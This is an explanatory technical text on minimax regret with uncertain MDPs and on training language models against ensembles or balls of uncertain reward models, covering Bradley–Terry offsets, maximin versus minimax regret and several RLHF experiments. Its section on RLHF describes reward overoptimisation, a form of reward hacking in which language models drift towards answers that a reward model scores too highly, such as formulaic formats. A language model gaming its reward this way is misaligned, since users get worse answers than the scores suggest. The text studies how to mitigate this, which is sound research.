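Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) study uncertain dynamics in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*. They prove that finding a single minimax regret policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard when the policy must be deterministic and memoryless, meaning that each action depends only on the current state. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. A clause might require that x_1 is true, x_4 is false or x_7 is true.

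The proof creates one model for each clause. In every model, the agent assigns true or false to each variable in order. As soon as a choice satisfies the model's clause, the agent earns 1 and the task ends. (With discounting, later rewards must be larger to offset the delay.) If no choice satisfies the clause, the agent earns nothing. Any clause can be satisfied on its own, so the best value is 1 in every model. A policy has zero regret in all the models only if its choices satisfy every clause, so finding such a policy solves the 3-SAT problem.

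The reward is the same in every model, and the models differ only in which choices end the task, so different dynamics are enough to make the problem hard. Randomising doesn't help, because a randomised policy has zero regret only if every set of choices it might make satisfies all the clauses. Maximin is equally hard here, because the best value is the same in every model, and the two rules agree whenever that is true.

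Checking a proposed policy is easy in this setting, because a planner can evaluate it in each model on the list. With independent uncertainty about the dynamics, even checking can be hard, because the number of possible models is exponential. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for deterministic memoryless policies, this version of the problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

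### Preparing more than one policy

Hardness results describe the worst case, and a good search can still solve many practical problems. Lutz and colleagues built a search algorithm, KAPS, that fixes the agent's actions in some states and leaves the others open. It then finds the best value in each model separately under these restrictions. This gives a lower bound on the largest regret of every policy with those fixed actions. KAPS discards all of these policies if the bound is at least as high as the largest regret of the best policy found so far.

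In a five-minute test on 13 problems, KAPS found the lowest regret on 11 and was within 0.01 of the lowest on the other two. It proved that its policy was optimal on nine problems, while an earlier exact method did so on three. The method from Rigter and colleagues sometimes did much worse. On a taxi problem, its largest regret was 38.9, compared with 12.5 for KAPS. However, the test restricted the Rigter method to policies that depend only on the current state, which removed the advantage of its timed plans.

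One group of problems concerned machine maintenance with uncertain labour and material costs. A designer who accepts randomised policies could use the linear program for a finite list of rewards, and would need KAPS only if the policy had to be deterministic. Requiring that may be reasonable, since maintenance staff or regulators might not accept a procedure that chooses actions at random.

KAPS can also prepare several policies when the correct model will become known just before the agent acts. For example, a rescue team might practise a few plans and choose one after surveying the disaster area. Lutz and colleagues found that adding a second policy always produced the largest drop in regret. Two policies eliminated regret in the power-management and frozen-lake problems, and in the other problems further policies reduced it by smaller amounts. Each test problem had between 5 and 20 possible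 models, so two policies often did nearly as well as a separate policy for each model.

For an agent with an uncertain reward, the equivalent would be a user who tells it which hypothesis is correct just before it starts. With only two hypotheses, the garden robot could then prepare both policies, Shortcut and Wait, and have no regret. If nobody tells the robot, a second policy can help only as part of a random mixture.

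## What happens when language models are trained on uncertain reward models?

A language model is a policy in the sense used so far because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers infer one from human judgements. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred answers higher scores, and train the language model to write answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

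If training goes on long enough, the reward model's score often keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the language model drifts towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is called overoptimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking. One remedy is to train cautiously against several possible rewards, using a rule such as maximin value or minimax regret. The result then depends on which features of a learned reward the data determine.

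### What pairwise comparisons determine

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ for prompt x as

σ[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Developers choose the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

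The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*, adding a constant C(x) to the rewards of all answers to prompt x therefore changes none of the probabilities. This means each reward model has an arbitrary offset for every prompt. Reward models fitted to labels on single answers, such as whether a summary agrees with its source, have no such offset.

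The scale is less arbitrary, because a reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that people choose one answer over the other. But the gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much is at stake. If people prefer A to B 90 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is 2.2. If a quarter of the labels are flipped by mistake, A wins only 70 per cent of the recorded comparisons and the gap falls to 0.85, although nobody has changed their mind. The scale also depends on the assumed formula. If the developers had used σ of half the gap, the fitted rewards would be twice as large.

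Comparing regrets across such reward models treats equal log-odds as equal losses. This unit is well defined but questionable, because a spelling mistake that everyone notices can produce a larger reward gap than a moral question on which people are divided.

### Shifting one reward model in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that developers fit to the same comparisons from different random starting points, and each model is a reward hypothesis. To train a language model on an ensemble, developers usually combine the models' scores for each answer into a single number. They may take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance. The last option penalises answers the models disagree on.

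Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt, and λ is 1. The last two rows show the same answers after we add 3 to all of Model 3's scores.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | **2** |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1 | **3** | 1 | 0.33 |
| A, Model 3 shifted | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B, Model 3 shifted | 5 | 3 | 4 | **4** | **3** | **3.33** |

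The shift doesn't change how well the Bradley–Terry model fits. The mean ranks B first in both cases, because the shift adds 1 to both means. The minimum and the mean minus the variance both switch from A to B. A different shift, subtracting 3 from Model 2's original scores, switches the median from B to A.

The minimum changes for the reason given earlier for maximin. The variance changes because offsets c_i turn the variance of the scores r_i into

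Var(r) + 2 Cov(r, c) + Var(c).

The last term is the same for every answer, but the covariance is not. An answer looks less controversial if the models that score it low happen to have high offsets, as Model 3 does for B after the shift.

The shift doesn't affect minimax regret. Whatever the offsets, A's largest regret is 3, under Model 1, and B's is 1, under Model 3. A language model trained to minimize its largest regret therefore gives B if it can't randomize between answers.

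Unlike maximin and minimax regret, the variance rule can lead to a different choice when every score from every model is multiplied by the same positive number. Multiplying by 0.1, for example, divides the mean by 10 but the variance by 100. In the first two rows, B would then score 0.27 and A 0.2, so the choice would move to B. Developers who use this rule must choose λ to suit the units, even when all the models share them. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem.

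Taking the minimum across reward models separately for each answer is also more pessimistic than maximin over policies. Suppose one model scores two answers 10 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 10. Giving each answer half the time is worth 5 under both models. But the minimum for each answer is 0, so every policy appears to be worth 0. As with the robot that crossed two gardens, the opponent can choose a different hypothesis for each case.

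### Two early tests of ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers. On those labels they trained five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then used them to improve a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

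One way to use a reward model is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance rule did not overoptimise, even when the researchers mislabelled 25 per cent of the pairs. The mean overoptimised when pairs were mislabelled. All three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

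The researchers also trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values, removed the rest. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent overoptimisation, and performance dropped noticeably.

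These are good results for worst-case training, but differences in the models' offsets could have affected what the rules measured. The formulas take the minimum and variance of the models' scores directly, and the main text does not describe centring the scores first. The five models started from the same pretrained network and saw the same data, which may have kept their offsets close, but the Bradley–Terry fit does not constrain the offsets.

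Eisenstein and colleagues wrote that if reward models choose different constants, the minimum and the median are "meaningless". They therefore added a small penalty to the training objective, proportional to

[r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²,

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Shifting both rewards by the same amount costs nothing in the Bradley–Terry fit, so a reward model can lower the penalty by moving the pair's average to zero. This is a reference-policy normalisation, which assumes that the two compared answers have the same average value under every reward model.

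If A and B in the table are the compared pair, centring gives A scores of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and B the same numbers with opposite signs. Choosing the answer with the higher minimum score then gives B, as minimax regret did. With only two answers, the two rules always agree, ties aside, because a centred score is half of an answer's lead over the other. With more answers, the rules can again choose different ones.

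Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks at each of several sizes and fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs gave different answers the top score out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries and for a helpful assistant. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model.

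The minimum did worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. This conflicts with the earlier results, but the two studies used different labels, tasks and networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of centring. Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the reward models shared, and no way of combining reward hypotheses can correct an error they all contain. For example, assistants learned to overuse formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short.

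### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single game. An ensemble normally gives each reward model equal weight. Suppose an opponent can reweight the models to lower an answer's average score, but must pay β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. The lowest total the opponent can reach is

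−β log [average over the models of e^(−r_i/β)].

When β is very large, the penalty for reweighting is so high that the opponent leaves the weights alone, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

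In the original table, answer A scores 2 at every β because all the reward models give it the same reward. Answer B scores 2.38 when β is 2 and 1.96 when β is 1, so the choice switches from B to A as β falls from 2 to 1.

The variance rule is only an approximation when the scores aren't normally distributed, and it can be far too pessimistic. With λ = 1, it gave B a score of 0.33, whereas the exact formula gives 1.54. No model scores B below 1, and Hahami and colleagues note that no reweighting of the ensemble could justify a score below the lowest one. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of models provides little information about the distribution's finer shape. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent.

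In this formula, adding c_i to the scores of model i multiplies its term in the average by e^(−c_i/β). This affects the ranking of answers exactly as multiplying the model's weight by that factor would, so arbitrary offsets make the ensemble's effective prior arbitrary too. With β at 1, the shift of 3 in the table has the same effect as dividing Model 3's weight by about 20. With a very large β, the factor is close to 1 and the formula approaches the mean, whose ranking of answers doesn't depend on the offsets.

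Hahami and colleagues say the choice of rule depends on what the developer assumes about the reward model. The mean suits a developer who thinks the uncertainty is unimportant, the minimum suits one who thinks the model could be arbitrarily wrong, and the variance rule suits one who thinks its errors are roughly normal. In their simplest version, β is also the strength of the KL penalty on the language model, though they say the two need not be equal.

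### Subtracting the value of answers in the dataset

Theorists of offline preference learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of comparisons, deal with the free offset inside the objective. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, first find the reward function that best explains the comparisons. They then keep every reward function that explains them almost as well, and choose the policy that attains

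max over π of min over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(reference)].

The reference is a fixed distribution of behaviour, and the researchers generally recommend the one that produced one of the two trajectories in each recorded comparison. They explain that the data can narrow down the difference between two trajectories' rewards but not the reward of a single trajectory. Without subtracting the reference's reward, the set could contain many reward functions that express the same preferences at different levels, and the minimum would come from the lowest one. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same reason for calling the reference policy "essential".

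As with Syed and Schapire's apprentice, the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference policy under every reward in the set, provided the agent can follow the reference policy. Zhan and colleagues also prove that their method nearly matches any target policy whose behaviour the data cover well, using a number of comparisons that grows polynomially. The optimisation is hard in general, so they suggest replacing the strict limit on the reward set with a penalty.

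### A ball of rewards around one learned reward

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles take extra memory and computation. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead use a single reward model and assume the true reward could be any reward close to it. This lets them compare maximin value and minimax regret on the same set of rewards.

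Fix a prompt and list its n possible answers. Let r̂_i be the learned reward of answer i and π_i the probability that the language model gives it. The reward set contains every list of rewards s_1, …, s_n with

|s_1 − r̂_1| + … + |s_n − r̂_n| ≤ δ.

The budget δ is the total error the opponent may introduce. The researchers start from a more general set, a Wasserstein ball of probability distributions over rewards, which allows for users with different tastes. Only the average reward affects a policy's value, so the general set reduces to the set defined by δ.

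Under maximin, the opponent does the most damage by taking the whole budget off the likeliest answer. The lowest value is

(sum over i of π_i r̂_i) − δ × (largest π_i).

Under minimax regret, the opponent picks a rival answer k and adds the whole budget to its reward. The rival gains δ, while the language model gains only δπ_k because it sometimes gives that answer too. The largest regret is therefore

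max over k of [r̂_k − (sum over i of π_i r̂_i) + δ(1 − π_k)].

Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Probabilities of the three answers | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 1.25 | **0.75** |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 2.67 |

Maximin splits the probability evenly between the top two answers, so that a cut to either one's reward hurts only half the time. Minimax regret puts 3/4 on the first answer and 1/4 on the second. With that split, the opponent gains equally from raising either answer's reward, and hedging further would lose more under the learned reward than it saved.

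Wang and colleagues show that the minimax regret policy always has this form, which they compare to filling a vessel with water. There is a threshold t, and every answer other than the best one gets probability

(r̂_i − t)/δ if r̂_i is above t, and zero otherwise.

The best answer gets the rest. To find t, we start at the highest reward and move down. Lowering t reduces the opponent's best target but shifts probability onto worse answers. We stop when the amounts by which the rewards exceed t add up to δ, or earlier if going further would make the gaps between the best answer and the answers above t add up to more than δ. In the example, t is 1.5, because 3 and 2 exceed it by 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2. The second answer's probability is then 0.5/2, or 1/4.

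Minimax regret is unusually easy to compute here, although it is NP-hard for general linear bounds on the reward. A prompt is a one-step decision, and the opponent needs to consider only one extra reward vector per answer. The problem also separates into one problem per prompt if the language model can adjust its answers to each prompt independently. A real network can't quite do that, because the same parameters produce all its answers.

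The two rules respond differently as the budget grows.

| Budget δ | Maximin value | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 4 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.63, 0.38, 0 |
| 6 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.56, 0.39, 0.06 |

Maximin jumps from one even split to the next, ignoring the ranking among the answers it includes, while minimax regret shifts gradually and keeps favouring better answers. The difference is greater when there are several close runners-up. With rewards of 3, 2, 2 and 2 and a budget of 2, maximin gives each answer a probability of 1/4. Minimax regret puts all the probability on the first answer, because hedging across the other three would add more regret than it removed.

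If we triple the learned rewards to 9, 6 and 0 but keep δ at 2, both rules put all the probability on the first answer. Raising the second answer's reward by 2 brings it only to 8, so no reward in the set can change which answer is best. Tripling δ as well would restore the original probabilities. A developer who switches to a reward model with a different scale, perhaps because its labels were less noisy, must therefore reset δ. The arbitrary reward scale that affected minimax regret in earlier sections matters here through the choice of δ.

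Adding a constant to the learned reward shifts the whole ball without changing either rule's choice, because the same reward model sets the zero point for every reward in the ball. Subtracting 1 from the reward of each of the n answers uses n units of the budget, even though it changes no preference between answers. If we enlarged the set to include every reward that differs from a member only by a constant, as the Bradley–Terry model suggests, each policy's largest regret would stay the same, but its lowest value would be unboundedly negative.

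### When the learned ranking is correct

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward is an increasing function of the learned one, then for any budget the minimax regret policy has at least as high a true value as the maximin policy. Under this assumption, the reward model ranks every answer correctly, even if its numbers are wrong. They prove this by showing that, for every j, minimax regret gives the top j answers at least as much total probability as maximin does. In the example, minimax regret gives the best answer a probability of 3/4, while maximin gives it 1/2.

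The theorem's assumption that the ranking is correct is a strong one. If it holds, a language model that ignored the uncertainty and always gave the top answer would do better than one following either rule. The theorem therefore compares how much reward the two rules lose when caution is unnecessary, but overoptimisation occurs because reward models rank some answers wrongly. If the true rewards in the example were 2, 3 and 0, maximin's even split would earn 2.5 and minimax regret's mixture only 2.25.

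A second argument doesn't assume a correct ranking. Wang and colleagues bound each method's true regret among policies close to the initial language model. For maximin, the bound depends on how often the best such policy gives answers that the data rarely cover. For minimax regret, it depends on how much that policy differs from other policies that might be best, with differences on rarely covered answers counting more. Where all these policies give the same rarely covered answers, the shared part cancels, but if they give different ones, the bound for minimax regret can be larger than the bound for maximin.

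### A training experiment with both rules

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues adapt the exact solution by modifying a standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and trains the model to give above-average answers more often. For a single reward model, this is variance normalisation within each prompt. The regret method adds a bonus to answers that score well but have a low probability. Because it adds the bonus before the normalisation, δ must still suit the units of the reward.

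The "hard" variant gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, while the "soft" variant spreads it over the group. The version in the main comparison also increases the budget as the language model moves away from its starting point.

The experiment used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, 16 sampled answers per prompt, 300 updates and five random seeds. A small reward model provided the training reward, and a separate, larger reward model scored the results on held-out prompts. The two reward models ranked 85.7 per cent of 5,000 pairs of answers in the same order. The table gives each method's highest improvement over the initial language model, as scored by the larger reward model, and the improvement in the training reward at the same point.

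| Method | Peak improvement, judge | Improvement in training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, soft with growing budget | **1.43** | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Minimax regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Maximin value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both regret variants did much better than maximin, which did worse than ignoring uncertainty. But the hard variant also did worse than GRPO and PPO. The advantage over ordinary training therefore depends on the soft bonus and the growing budget as well as on minimax regret.

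The tuning may also have favoured the regret method, which won. The researchers describe a grid search over the form of the bonus, the budget and a smoothing parameter for that method, but only a fixed budget for maximin. They tuned using the judge's scores, and the reported peak is the best point on each curve according to the same judge. The judge was not used directly in the language model's updates, but its scores were not independent of the training, because the researchers had fine-tuned the training reward model on 20,000 comparisons that the judge had labelled.

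The judge is a reward model, so its scores have their own units. Subtracting the initial language model's score gives the judge's scores and the training reward a common zero but not a common scale. Wang and colleagues report the difference between the two columns as a sign of overoptimisation, and it is smallest for the soft regret method among the methods in the table. Rescaling either reward model would change that difference but not the ranking within the judge's column. It is unknown whether people would rank the answers in the same order, and the language model is far smaller than those that companies deploy.

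The results varied in a plausible way with the quality of the training reward. When the training reward agreed with the judge on 73.6 per cent of pairs, overoptimisation was more severe and the methods differed more in performance. They performed similarly when agreement rose to 95.2 per cent, since there was little error left to guard against.

The ensemble's five reward models came from different small networks with differently calibrated scores, so the researchers standardised each model's scores with a running mean and standard deviation. This removes one overall offset and scale per model, but may not necessarily remove offsets that vary by prompt. The other methods used a different reward model, so the ensemble's lower scores may reflect weaker reward models as much as the rule for combining them.

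### Evidence for worst-case value

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) test a method that maximises reward under a worst-case assumption against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method scored up to 13.0 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for how well a language model responds to requests.

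Rashidinejad and Tian's theory explains why caution about value can help. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the worse of two answers 27 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by one unit, so a worse answer that appears in only one comparison may look good by luck. In their example, which has three possible answers and rewards between 0 and 1, DPO and several related methods lose more than 0.15 this way with a probability of at least about 10 per cent. Staying close to the initial model doesn't prevent this loss.

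The opposite error can also occur when a good answer with few comparisons looks bad by chance, and training then makes a good initial model worse. Standard guarantees for worst-case methods don't rule this out, because they only ensure that the trained model matches policies that the data cover well. Rashidinejad and Tian address it by gradually adjusting the preference labels so that untrustworthy comparisons have less effect. Their benchmark gains come from combining this technique with a worst-case method, and the main comparisons are with DPO and similar methods. The results are evidence that worst-case value can improve on ordinary training, but the experiments don't compare it with minimax regret.

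Maximin's poor result in the experiment by Wang and colleagues is also weaker evidence about ensembles than it may seem. When Coste and colleagues took the minimum over five reward models, an answer lost score only if some model rated it low, which tends to happen for answers unlike those in the training data. In the ball around a single reward, by contrast, the opponent can subtract δ from any answer's score, however much data supports it. Maximin then penalises a language model for giving any one answer too often, whether or not that answer's score is in doubt.
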